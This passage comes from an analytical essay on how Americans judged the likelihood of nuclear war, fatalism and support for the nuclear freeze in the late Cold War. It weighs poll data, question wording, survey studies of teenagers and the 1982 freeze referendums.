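If the relationship is causal, fear of nuclear war had an effect that a researcher who counted only letters and marches would have missed. A frightened person can save less without believing that politicians will listen. But Russett and Slemrod measured fear from every source, including the news and people's own temperaments, so their results cannot show how much the warnings contributed. Even if fear does reduce saving, a warning would have this effect only if it made people think war more likely or their own survival less likely. *The Day After* lowered viewers' estimates of their own chances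 of survival, but the studies of the film did not ask about savings.

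## How likely Americans thought nuclear war was, 1979 to 1989

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports falling percentages on Gallup's ten-year question, which are the clearest sign that Americans became less afraid of war during the 1980s. But the first reading, 52 percent, dates from the end of 1983, when *The Day After* and nuclear winter were already in the news, so it cannot show what Americans expected before those warnings.

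Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, counted about 200 times since 1944 that pollsters had asked Americans whether they expected a world war. Pollsters almost stopped asking after 1963. Anyone studying the 1980s has to piece the trend together from questions that differ in wording, time period and answer options.

The table gives the main figures. The figures on world war within five years come from *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003), which draws on Smith's 1988 review of polls on nuclear anxiety. The 1976 figures are from Mueller, and the figures on survival are from Fiske. The figures on nuclear war come from *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa 1987), a survey report for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Quotation marks show the pollsters' words, and the rest is paraphrase.

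| Question | Date | Percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or higher | End of 1983 | 52 |
| The same | 1989 | 29 |
| Expects the United States to fight in a "world war" within ten years | Spring 1976 | 43 |
| Expects the United States to fight in a "war" within ten years | Spring 1976 | 57 |
| Expects a world war within five years | Korean War, highest reading | 76 |
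| The same | August 1959 | 19 |
| The same | September 1961 | 53 |
| The same | April 1963 | 24 |
| Calls nuclear war "likely" or "very likely", with "50-50" on the answer card | 1978 | 28.7 |
| Calls nuclear war "likely" or "very likely", with only "likely" and "unlikely" read out | May and June 1987 | 39.1 |
| Rates own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor | 1950s | About 40 |
| The same | 1983 | About 70 |
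| Had "the atomic bomb or fallout" on their mind in the past week (small Illinois communities) | Spring 1962 | 28 |
| The same | During the Cuban Missile Crisis | 65 |

### Why the polls seem to disagree

Fiske concluded in a review that the average American thought a nuclear war within ten years was fairly unlikely. Gallup's 52 percent can fit with this conclusion because it includes everyone who put the chance at exactly 50 percent. In Nehnevajsa's 1978 survey, 29.9 percent of respondents chose "50-50". If a similar share felt that way in 1983, only about 22 percent of Americans thought a world war was more likely than not.

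Between the surveys of 1978 and 1987, the share of people who called nuclear war likely rose by 10 points, or a third, while the share who called it unlikely rose by 17 points, from 36.8 to 53.6 percent. Both could rise because the survey method changed. In 1978 interviewers visited people at home and handed them a card listing every answer, including "50-50". In 1987 they telephoned and offered only "likely" and "unlikely", which pushed people in the middle to one side or the other. The increase in "likely" answers alone therefore doesn't show that fear grew.

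Nehnevajsa scored each answer from 0 for "very unlikely" to 1 for "very likely" and averaged the scores. The average barely changed, from .469 in 1978 to .468 in 1987. This index is useful for comparing years, but it isn't a probability, because someone who says "unlikely" scores .25 whether they have in mind a chance of 25 percent or one in a thousand. Nehnevajsa's description of the result as close to a 50-50 chance of nuclear war is therefore unreliable.

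The number of years a question asks about makes an even larger difference. Mueller's figures from 160 polls between 1947 and 1963 imply that, on average, about 25 percent of Americans expected a world war within two years, 39 percent within five and 62 percent within ten. The number of years alone accounted for 70 percent of the variation between polls. These averages are rough because pollsters asked some versions mainly in tense years, but a headline that omits the number of years is still close to meaningless.

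Lifetime estimates can also sound more alarming than they are. In a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske cites, people on average gave a one-third chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes. For someone who expects to live another forty years and thinks the risk is the same in each decade, that is about 10 percent per decade, which most people would call unlikely. In a Chicago survey published the same year, the lifetime estimate was much higher, at one-half.

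Other changes in wording also had large effects. In the 1976 poll, half the sample was asked about "war" and half about "world war". The share expecting war was 14 points higher with "war", presumably because people who remembered Korea and Vietnam counted smaller wars. In the mid-1940s, the Roper poll let people answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" another big war. Fewer of its respondents expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten years in polls that asked the usual question. Mueller therefore thought it meaningless to say precisely how many Americans believed a world war was imminent, but reasonable to compare answers over time if the wording stayed the same.

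Some accounts cite a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. That result would be extraordinary, because it would match the highest five-year reading of the Korean War, when American troops were fighting Chinese ones. It would also mean that expectations fell steeply before Gallup's 1983 poll, which asked about a longer period. Someone may have misread a conditional question, though this is only a guess. Fiske reports that since 1946 between 63 and 79 percent of Americans had believed that any major war would be nuclear, which is very different from expecting one. Without the poll's wording, the 1981 figure should carry almost no weight.

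Expectations also varied with education. In Mueller's data, about 26 percent of people with a college education expected a world war within five years, compared with 34 percent of those whose schooling ended with high school and 42 percent of those with only a grade-school education. When the question covered ten years or more, the gap largely disappeared. College-educated people apparently thought a world war about as likely eventually as others did, but fewer of them expected it soon. A survey of students that asked about the next few years could therefore make the public look calmer than it was.

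### Steady averages and sharp swings

Fiske writes that beliefs about nuclear war changed remarkably little over four decades, while Smith describes nuclear anxiety as frequently rising and falling sharply. Both can be right, because Fiske compares typical answers from periods decades apart and Smith follows the polls through successive crises. The share expecting a world war within five years rose from 19 to 53 percent in two years, then fell to 24 percent less than two years later, a swing that surveys taken only in 1959 and 1963 would not have shown.

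The same applies to Nehnevajsa's index, which stayed between .415 and .469 in six surveys from 1963 to 1987. None of the six took place between 1978 and 1987, so expectations could have risen steeply after the invasion of Afghanistan and returned to their old level by 1987 without affecting the index. His results therefore don't contradict Gallup's, and they suggest that by 1987 the alarm of the early 1980s had little remaining effect on how likely people thought a nuclear war was.

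### What the timing says about the cause

According to Powell, Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982, at least ten months before Sagan's *Parade* article and *The Day After*, so neither can have caused the peak. The article and the film might still have slowed the decline that followed, and a yearly trend is too coarse to rule that out. But the national poll on the night of the film found no change in expectations of war, so a large effect is unlikely.

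The timing does not rule out the possibility that earlier warnings increased fear of war. The *Bulletin* had moved the Doomsday Clock forward in 1980 and 1981, and the freeze campaign was most visible in 1982. Campaigners may have made people more afraid of war, or people who were already afraid may have joined the campaign. Either could explain a peak in the same year.

The rival explanation is that Americans were reacting to what governments did and said. The General Social Survey, a regular national survey run by the research organisation NORC, tracked Americans' feelings about the Soviet Union. Smith, in *Red in the Morning*, reports that the share of Americans who expressed extreme dislike of the Soviet Union rose from about 23 percent in the mid-1970s to 45 percent in 1982, then fell to 27.5 percent by 1986. Powell describes much the same pattern for the fear of war. Smith attributes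 the growing hostility to Soviet conduct, including the arms build-up and the invasion of Afghanistan.

Support for higher defence spending doubled from 29 percent in 1978 to about 60 percent in 1980, just after the invasion and the seizure of American hostages in Iran, and then halved by 1982. Smith thinks it kept falling because spending had risen enough to satisfy people. Events may have driven both support for higher spending and the sense that war was near, but that support was already falling while the sense that war was near was reaching its peak.

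American leaders' statements are harder to judge. Reagan's "evil empire" speech came after the peak. His military build-up and the accompanying alarming claims about Soviet strength began in 1981, which fits the timing better. However, Smith (1983), in *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, found that the public at first expressed much more satisfaction with Reagan's harder line than with Carter's approach. People can approve of a tough policy and still think it makes war more likely, so this finding doesn't settle the matter.

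### Mueller's test on an earlier period

Mueller's study of the years 1947 to 1963 shows how to test this kind of explanation properly. He needed a measure of international tension that did not come from polls, so he used daily scores that two other researchers, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, had compiled from the front page of the *New York Times*. They had picked out the articles about belligerent or conciliatory behaviour by each side and given more weight to those with bigger headlines. Mueller added up the scores for various periods before each poll and used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. In outline, his result was:

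percent expecting war = baseline for the time period asked about + 0.03 × belligerent news from both sides in the past two months + 0.14 × Western belligerent news in the past ten days − 0.05 × Soviet conciliatory news in the past four months + an extra amount for the Korean War

These factors explained about two-thirds of the variation that the time period did not. The Korean War added about 14 points for most of its duration, beyond the effect of news about it, and some of the fear lasted for years after the armistice.

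Crises could quickly raise expectations of war. A NORC poll was under way in late November 1950, when Chinese forces entered the Korean War. Of the people interviewed from 24 to 27 November, 37 percent expected a world war within two years, compared with 58 percent of those interviewed over the next five days. The highest peaks did not last, however, and events from more than four months before a poll had little further effect, except on college-educated people. Soviet conciliatory gestures lowered expectations of war only after some months. Gestures made in the ten days before a poll were associated with slightly higher expectations, which Mueller took as a sign of suspicion.

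The later 1980s fit this pattern. By 1989 Americans had seen years of conciliatory news from Moscow, including the treaty of 1987, and Gallup's figure had fallen from 52 percent to 29 percent. The autumn of 1983 is harder to explain. It brought one alarming event after another, which should have raised expectations of war if events drove them, but Powell reports a decline from 1982. Perhaps expectations did rise for a few weeks, too briefly to alter the longer trend. In that case Gallup took its 52 percent reading during a temporary high, and the fall to 29 percent overstates the underlying change.

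Mueller found that Western belligerence in the ten days before a poll raised expectations of war, while Soviet belligerence in those days had no further effect once he controlled for the two-month total. He suggests that Americans found their own side's actions easier to interpret, and notes that newspapers paid more attention to statements from the White House than to those from the Kremlin. On this evidence, tough talk from a president such as Reagan could well have made people think war was closer.

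Mueller also found that neither the unemployment rate nor its change over the past year helped to predict expectations of war. Powell emphasises unemployment and the economy as part of the setting in which Americans received the nuclear warnings of 1983. Mueller's result makes it less likely that hard times raised the perceived chance of war in 1982, although they could still have affected how much attention people gave to that risk.

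Mueller tried scores of equations before settling on this regression, and such searching tends to make a model look better than it is. Pollsters had asked their questions at irregular intervals, so he could not use the standard corrections for data collected over time. He also had almost no polls from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The most serious problem for comparing events with warnings is that he measured events through newspaper coverage, so he could not determine whether people reacted to a crisis or to the way the press presented it. The regression does show that expectations followed ordinary news about what the two sides were doing, even without a film or a scientist to dramatise the danger.

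No equivalent regression for the 1980s appears to exist. Events and government conduct are still the more likely main cause of the rise and fall, because they began early enough, can explain both the rise and the decline, and had a similar effect in earlier decades. The freeze campaign and the Clock may have contributed to the peak, but nobody has measured how much.

A rise in the fear of war would not necessarily have helped the campaign. Mueller compared people's answers across questions and found that those who expected war tended to be hawks, while those who did not were more likely to support arms limitation and oppose the use of nuclear weapons. His data come from the 1940s and 1950s, and the relationship may have weakened by 1982.

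### Expected survival

Americans did become much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. Fiske reports that the share who rated their own chances as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in Gallup's 1983 figures. She describes the increase as steady over the decades, so most of it must have come before the warnings of the 1980s.

In the early 1950s, 68 percent of Americans thought the military could protect them completely in an atomic attack or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s the weapons had changed and people no longer believed this. Fiske thinks this was probably because they saw the Soviet Union as ahead in the arms race and did not think a nuclear war could stay limited.

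Nehnevajsa's respondents also had a fairly realistic idea of whether they lived near a target. In 1987, 71.7 percent thought their area faced a medium or high danger of attack in a nuclear war, and 74 percent lived in such areas according to the government's classification. Only 3.3 percent volunteered that people in their area would have no chance if war came the following week, and 63 percent thought the nation could rebuild. However, interviewers had not offered "no chance" as an answer, and Nehnevajsa acknowledges that more people would probably have chosen it if they had.

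He goes too far when he converts these answers into numbers of survivors. The average answer about survival in "next week's war" was .274 on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", and he treats this as a prediction that 27 percent of the population, or 66.6 million people, would live. But calling the chances "bad" is not the same as estimating that a quarter of the population would survive.

In the 1987 survey, less than four years after Sagan's campaign, about four in ten people had heard of nuclear winter, and they knew little about it. It is therefore doubtful that the prediction much affected how people rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war.

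### Worry, and the country's most important problem

Fiske found that most people did not think about nuclear war often, even though they put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about one in three and expected to die in it. When interviewers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people typically mentioned fear, terror and worry. Their mental pictures of it were rather impersonal. In the Pittsburgh survey, people described ruined cities and barren land more than human suffering, and about twice as much of what they said was abstract as concrete.

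Worrying about a war is also different from expecting one, so polls that ask only about worry are poor evidence of how likely people thought war was. In a study of American high-school seniors that Powell cites, the students who worried most often about nuclear war were no more likely than others to think that annihilation was coming.

Another common measure is an open question that asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. Few people answered "nuclear war". In *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) used experiments to investigate whether people who didn't name it thought the threat unimportant or simply didn't think of it when they had to supply an answer themselves. A war that may never happen, however terrible it would be, is easier to overlook than an immediate problem such as being out of work.

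Researchers can separate these possibilities by asking a random half of a sample the open question and giving the other half a list that includes nuclear war. If many more people choose nuclear war from the list, the open question was partly measuring how readily it came to mind. But a list also biases answers, because it reminds people of a danger they might not have considered and leaves out problems they might have preferred to name.

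Such measures gave very different results in NORC's interviews in two Illinois communities during and just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. When interviewers mentioned the atomic bomb or fallout, 65 percent said it had been on their minds that week. But when people described in their own words what had bothered them, only 2 percent of the worries they listed were about surviving a war. Many more were about the Cuban situation in general, and some of those answers no doubt included a fear of war that the coding did not capture.

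When a threat dominates the news, many people do name it in answer to the open question. In November 1962, 31 percent of Americans named Cuba as the country's most important problem, and another 21 percent gave answers about the threat of war or the Cold War. By the following September, only 3 percent named Cuba. The Illinois interviews suggest that even this crisis changed few people's daily lives. Only 11.5 percent said they had done anything differently because of it, and about 4 percent had done something for their own safety or survival.

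## Did the warnings produce fatalism?

Most Americans expected to die if a nuclear war came, yet few of them worried about it often or did anything about it. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) called this a "peculiar failure of response" by hundreds of millions of people who acknowledged an immediate threat to their existence. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied Hiroshima survivors, proposed in works such as *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982) that people shut off their feelings when a threat is overwhelming.

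If Lifton was right, a more frightening warning could leave people feeling less. Before *The Day After* aired, freeze campaigners feared that it would numb viewers with hopelessness and make them more apathetic, according to a *Newsweek* report that Powell quotes. Josh Baran, the antinuclear groups' media coordinator, worried that the film might do nothing except "depress 60 million people".

### Worry, despair, fatalism and numbing

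People who wrote about the public's reaction often treated four different things as one.

| Reaction | What it means | How a researcher could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry | Repeated anxious thoughts about nuclear war | Ask how often people worry about it |
| Despair | Hopelessness about the future because of nuclear weapons | Ask how hopeful people feel about their own future and humanity's |
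| Fatalism | The belief that nothing people do can prevent a nuclear war | Ask whether anyone could prevent one, and how |
| Psychic numbing | A shutting-off of feeling because the threat is overwhelming | Look for signs of a feeling that the person does not report |

Fatalism, worry and hopelessness do not always occur together. According to Fiske, survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war was likely and impossible to prevent, which makes them fatalists. But they thought they could live through it, and they did not report being worried. Antinuclear activists sometimes reported more worry than other people but less hopelessness.

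Numbing is the hardest of the four to measure, because someone who has shut off a fear and someone who has never thought much about the subject will both tell an interviewer that they aren't worried. Kause and colleagues describe a 1991 attempt by Gwartney-Gibbs and Lach, who asked people whether nuclear war was a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings. Only the question about blocking comes close to Lifton's idea. Chandler published a scale the same year that counted overly optimistic views of humanity's ability to deal with nuclear weapons as "denial", so a person who had thought carefully about deterrence and trusted it could appear to be in denial.

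*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* uses "psychic numbing" to mean insensitivity to rising death tolls. Its experiments don't test whether people shut off fear for their own safety.

### American high-school seniors, 1975 to 1984

The best evidence on despair comes from Monitoring the Future, an annual University of Michigan survey of high-school seniors that began in 1975. According to Beardslee's *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986), Jerald Bachman and his associates drew a probability sample of about 130 public and private schools from 48 states each spring. Between 77 and 85 percent of the selected students took part, more than 16,000 a year from 1976 to 1982. Nuclear war was one of several national problems covered in the survey, so students had little reason to think it was the researchers' main interest.

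Diamond and Bachman (1986), in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, used these surveys to separate "concern" from "despair". Concern meant worrying often about the chance of nuclear war. Despair meant thinking that "nuclear or biological annihilation" was likely and that the human race would probably not survive. Despair in this sense describes beliefs more than feelings. It is not quite fatalism, because a student could expect annihilation and still think that a different policy would prevent it.

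Concern rose steeply between 1976 and 1982. The share of boys who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 to 31.2 percent, and the share who said they never worried fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent. Girls' answers changed in much the same way. The share of students who agreed that annihilation would probably come within their lifetime rose about half as much, from 23.1 to 35.3 percent of boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent of girls.

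Diamond and Bachman nevertheless concluded that young people had not become fatalistic, but had tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem. This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the rising share who expected annihilation. For an eighteen-year-old, "within my lifetime" covers fifty years or more, and most seniors in 1982 still agreed that humanity had come through tough times before and would do so again. The word "retreat" also implies that the students were avoiding an unpleasant truth. They may have thought, as most adults did, that a war in the next few years was unlikely.

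Concern and despair were almost unrelated, according to a companion paper, *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*. A rough calculation shows what this means in practice. If worrying often and expecting annihilation were completely independent, the share of boys in 1982 who expected annihilation but did not often worry about nuclear war would have been:

0.353 × (1 − 0.312) = 0.24

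So about 24 percent of the boys would have expected the worst without worrying about it often, and another 11 percent would have done both.

Concern and despair also went with different attitudes to politics. Students high in concern were more interested in government and social problems, more inclined to take part in politics and more confident that they could influence it. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so their worry did not simply reflect sympathy with the peace movement. Students high in despair took little interest in government, distrusted political institutions and avoided mainstream politics. They were also more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life.

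These correlations don't show that fear of nuclear war made students withdraw from politics. A teenager who already feels worthless and alienated may be pessimistic about everything, including the survival of the human race. The survey also missed teenagers who had dropped out of school, and despair may have been more common among them.

Diamond and Bachman suggested that arguments about how soon a war might come could influence the public more than arguments about how much it would destroy. *The Day After* and the nuclear winter campaign had concentrated on the destruction. But Diamond and Bachman inferred this from trends in the survey and did not test it by showing students different messages.

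### Other surveys of young people

Several surveys outside the United States also found much worry but little sign of fatalism. In Sweden, 42 percent of 917 adolescents aged 13 to 15 named nuclear war as their greatest worry, but three-quarters believed that various actions could help prevent it. In Finland, 81 percent of 6,851 respondents aged 12 to 18 mentioned war when asked in a health questionnaire for their three main fears. Those who were confident that they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change.

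John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 Californian students in May 1983. They gave the students a list of twenty common worries, including nuclear war, bad grades and a parent's death, and 58 percent said nuclear war worried them. The students who worried most about nuclear war had higher self-esteem than the others and were more hopeful that people could prevent it.

American students seem to have been more fatalistic than Soviet ones. Eric Chivian and his associates gave a similar questionnaire to 293 children at two Soviet summer camps in 1983. Almost 90 percent found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing, but 75 percent were positive about the possibility of preventing it, compared with 25 percent of American students. The Soviet children were even more pessimistic than the Americans about surviving a war, so believing that war would be terrible did not have to produce fatalism.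 However, one of the camps was for children chosen for their achievements, and nearly all the children had taken part in official peace education. Some may have been repeating what their teachers had told them.

As with adults, estimates of how many young people expected a war depended heavily on the question. In a 1984 national Gallup survey of 514 American teenagers, 51 percent thought a nuclear war in their lifetimes somewhat likely and 15 percent very likely. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, reports that only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. Many people who call a war "somewhat likely" presumably don't expect one.

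Researchers also disagreed about whether young people who feared nuclear war were otherwise troubled. In work that Fiske summarises, the psychologist M. D. Newcomb linked nuclear anxiety to drug use, low self-esteem and a lack of social support. But when Offer and his colleagues interviewed 356 high-school juniors in the Chicago area, those who raised nuclear issues did not differ from the rest in drug abuse, delinquency or ability to cope. Mixing concern with despair in a single measure of "nuclear anxiety" may explain some of this disagreement, because such a measure could correlate with good or poor adjustment depending on how much of each it included.

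Newcomb's Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire had separate scales for concern, fear for the future, denial and support for nuclear weapons. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcomb gave it to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden for *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (1990). Women scored higher than men on concern and fear for the future, and lower on denial. The men may have been shutting out fear, but they may also have been less worried or less willing to admit worry.

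Even where poor mental health and nuclear fear go together, it is hard to tell which came first. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* describes a 2023 study in which Abanoub Riad and his colleagues asked almost 600 university students in the Czech Republic questions adapted from the Cold War. Students with more general anxiety and depression also had more nuclear anxiety, but Riad points out that a single round of questions cannot establish the cause.

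### Why the early studies overstated distress

The first studies of the period were bleaker than the large surveys, partly because of how researchers chose and questioned young people. Beardslee and John Mack questioned 1,143 high-school students in three cities between 1978 and 1980. They asked the first group what the word "nuclear" brought to mind and how the threat of nuclear war had affected them. One student answered "the world's final demise". Beardslee later acknowledged that the sampling was not systematic, that the students knew what the researchers were interested in, and that nobody had compared nuclear war with the students' other worries.

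Young people's answers were much less alarming when researchers didn't bring up nuclear war. Goodman and her colleagues interviewed 31 Boston-area adolescents about nuclear war, and all of them said the weapons affected their lives daily. When Offer's team asked the Chicago students a general question about the world's problems, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy.

Journalists also reported some very weak evidence. Powell quotes a *Newsweek* article in which a theology teacher in Houston said 95 percent of the freshmen at a presentation on the history of war doubted they would live to 40. Students who have just heard a talk about war are a poor guide to what teenagers normally expect.

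Some of the clinical reports came from therapists known as peace activists, whose patients were probably more concerned about nuclear war than most people. Fiske also warned researchers about false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own views. A psychologist who thinks about nuclear war every day can easily conclude that a calm patient is suppressing fear.

After a series of long interviews, the psychiatrist Robert Coles argued that deep concern about nuclear war was largely confined to upper-class children whose parents belonged to the antinuclear movement. He did not say how many children he interviewed or how he chose them. Bachman's surveys contradicted this claim. They found few class differences in worry, and high school seniors who did not plan to attend college were more pessimistic than those who did. Coles was right that researchers needed to know whether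 the worry affected children's lives. As of 1986, according to Beardslee, no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness, and no large study had examined the question.

### Hamilton's five types

Scott Hamilton and his colleagues at Colorado State University sorted people by how they thought about the threat of nuclear war. Fiske summarises five types from their unpublished 1985 work.

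| Type | View of nuclear war | Reported feelings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romanticist | Fundamental human goodness will prevent it | Little worry or anxiety |
| Hedonist | It is highly probable, which justifies immediate gratification | Moderate worry and anxiety |
| Altruistic fatalist | It is quite possible and nobody can prevent it, so people should work for the good of humanity in the meantime | Little anxiety |
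| Deterrentist | It is moderately probable | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmist | Disarmament is the right response to it | The most worry and anxiety |

Romanticists think war won't happen and altruistic fatalists think nobody can stop it, but both groups are fairly calm. A pollster who asked only about worry would put them in the same group. The altruistic fatalists also show that fatalists aren't always selfish or inactive.

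Fiske called this evidence preliminary and did not report how many people belonged to each type, so the typology is useful for describing forms of fatalism but does not measure how common they were. Hamilton's group later expanded it to nine orientations, which Kause and colleagues found in few other studies.

### Numbing or ordinary inattention?

A simpler explanation for the public's silence is that people ignore most political issues most of the time. Fiske points out that few Americans did much in politics beyond voting, if that, so their inaction over nuclear weapons may not need a special theory. Schell's puzzle also depends on the claim that people acknowledged an immediate threat. In Gallup figures from 1983, about a quarter of Americans thought nuclear war very unlikely and another quarter fairly unlikely, so they had no need to numb themselves to the danger.

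Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by vividly reminding people of the threat. A reminder should make people think and worry more if they are merely inattentive, but it may make them turn away if they are numb because the threat is overwhelming. After the television film *The Day After* aired, people thought more about nuclear war, some worried more, and fewer said that they put the threat out of their minds. This favours inattention but isn't conclusive, because the people most determined to avoid the subject may not have watched the film or answered surveys about it.

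Another test of Lifton's theory would be to compare nuclear war with other issues. The theory would gain support if people who were active on taxes, schools and pollution fell silent about nuclear war. The high-school surveys suggest a more ordinary pattern, since students who worried about nuclear war also cared more about other social problems, while those in despair had little interest in government. But Diamond and Bachman did not set out to test the theory, and a defender could reply that numbing spreads from nuclear war to the rest of life.

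A Canadian survey is the best evidence that people who reported no fear of nuclear war were numb to it. In 1984 Sommers and colleagues questioned more than a thousand Toronto students and found that those who said they had no fear of nuclear war expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning their own futures. The researchers thought these students might be at high risk of difficulties. Numbing would explain the finding, but it would be explained equally well if these teenagers had lost interest in most things for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

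The most direct test would look for feelings that people do not report. A researcher could measure heart rate and sweating while people who claim not to worry about nuclear war think about it, then compare the results with their reactions to another grim subject. None of the studies described here measured bodily reactions. Long interviews with a representative sample might also help, but Fiske wrote in 1986 that such research had apparently not yet been done. Lifton may have been right about some people, but ordinary inattention explains the existing evidence at least as well and requires fewer assumptions.

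### How much fatalism there was, and where it came from

A sizeable minority of young Americans were very pessimistic. By Diamond and Bachman's definition, no more than about 36 percent of seniors could have been in despair in 1982, because a student also had to doubt that humanity would come through, and most did not doubt this. The share who were fatalistic in the strict sense is unknown. Powell found a close measure in a national poll from January 1985, a question on whether nuclear war was inevitable or might never occur, but he combined the answers with those to questions about whether war was likely.

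His rough yearly averages were 40.25 percent in 1982 and 38.86 percent in 1983, so fatalism does not appear to have jumped in 1983, the year of *The Day After* and nuclear winter.

Much of the pessimism predated the best-known warnings. The rise among American seniors was already clear by the spring of 1982, about eighteen months before Sagan's article and *The Day After*. In Britain, 52 percent of a representative sample of 15- to 18-year-olds said in 1983 that nuclear war in their lifetimes was extremely or quite likely. *Threads* came out the following year, and the figure in January 1985 was similar, at 48 percent, so these surveys don't show that the film made teenagers more pessimistic. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, dates public apathy even earlier, to 1963, when Americans welcomed the test-ban treaty as a first step towards ending the nuclear danger.

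Both earlier warnings and the events of those years could have contributed to the seniors' pessimism, as they could have to adults' expectations of war. In several surveys young people named television as a main source of information about nuclear war, but their answers did not separate the evening news from campaigners' warnings. The most direct link between a warning and despair is the increase in hopelessness after *The Day After*, but Schofield and Pavelchak found it in people who had not watched the film as well as in those who had.

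## What support for a nuclear freeze meant: question wording and trade-offs

In poll after poll in 1982 and 1983, more than 70 percent of Americans said they wanted a nuclear freeze. But in one of those polls, only 30 percent still wanted it if it would give the Soviet Union an advantage. What supporters meant depended on what they assumed a freeze would involve, and campaigners, politicians and pollsters described it differently.

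### What the campaign proposed

When Randall Forsberg, director of the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies in Massachusetts, wrote her "Call" in 1980, the peace movement was a collection of splinter groups. *Freezing the Arms Race* (Leavit, 1983), a teaching case for Harvard students, describes her strategy as a united front behind one simple theme.

Local campaigners turned the Call into petitions. One from Maryland asked for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons and on the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), an attack on the idea by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reprints the petition and objects that it ignores the complexities of arms control.

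A real treaty would have been complicated. In *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982), the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the campaign, expected the freeze to last about five years while the two sides negotiated reductions. They would have had to decide whether either side could replace old bombers one for one, and find a way to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones.

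The hardest part of a freeze was checking that neither side cheated. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) explained that each side could already watch the other deploy weapons and test whole missiles, but that it was much harder to detect weapons being produced or components being tested. The Federation of American Scientists accepted that inspectors would need the right to visit sites in the other country. It thought the Soviets might agree because they had already accepted such visits in principle during talks on a nuclear test ban.

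Politicians also used the word "freeze" for two different plans. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield wanted to freeze first and reduce afterwards. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner wanted both sides to reduce to equal levels before any freeze, and Reagan endorsed their version. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, the disagreement stemmed from different views of who was ahead. Kennedy and Hatfield's supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, while Jackson and Warner's thought a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead. A person who told a pollster that she favoured "a freeze" could have supported either plan.

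### The march and the 1982 referendums

The people who marched in New York in June 1982 were asking for more than a freeze. The march's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race -- Fund Human Needs", and TIME's *Freeze March* listed moving money out of military budgets among the marchers' aims. According to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), a former activist's account, campaigners delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

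Sources disagree about how many states voted on the freeze in 1982. Before the election of 2 November, TIME's *Despite ballot-box appeal, the antinuke movement is worried* counted nine, along with the District of Columbia and several cities. The Heritage Foundation lists eight states where it passed: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a textbook page, says ten states voted that year. The tenth is probably Wisconsin, which held a separate referendum mentioned in an opponents' press release at the Reagan Library. The most likely count is therefore nine states in November, eight of which passed the freeze, and ten over the whole year. Lowenthal and Freedman report that, including local votes, the freeze won in 25 of the 28 places that voted on it in November.

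About 18 million people voted on the freeze that autumn, and 10.7 million of them, or 60 percent, voted yes, according to the antinuclear group Nukewatch. Common Dreams claims that a third of the electorate took part, which is too high if "electorate" means everyone entitled to vote, since the country had more than 230 million people. TIME had written more carefully that nearly a third of the electorate would have the chance to vote on the freeze.

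The ballot wording made the proposal easy to support. California voters authorised their governor to write to the president and other officials. The letter would urge the government to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides." New Jersey's question, which Macmillan reprints, described a "mutual, verifiable halt" as the first step toward balanced reductions. Because the wording already made the freeze mutual and verified, voters could support it without saying what the United States should do if the Soviets refused inspection.

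To vote for a freeze, New Jersey's voters also had to endorse using the savings for "human needs and tax reduction", and Michigan's had to endorse moving the savings to civilian use, so some of them may have cared more about the money than about the missiles. Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that a freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of the 1983 request for strategic forces. That was about a seventh of the $101.9 billion deficit the administration was then predicting, so the savings would not have gone far.

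The Heritage Foundation argued that many people had used the vote to express a general hope that the nuclear danger would recede. This is plausible, because New Jersey's referendum was non-binding and California's produced only a letter. But voters did hear some of the argument about Soviet trustworthiness. An advertisement for the California measure, broadcast in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, raised the question of how Americans could stop building bombs "if we can't trust the Russians" and proposed that the two countries' leaders sit down and find a way.

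The freeze won 60 percent of the vote where it was on the ballot, compared with 70 percent or more in national polls. Support may have fallen once people heard both sides, but the gap could also reflect who lived in the places that voted, which were not a representative sample of the country.

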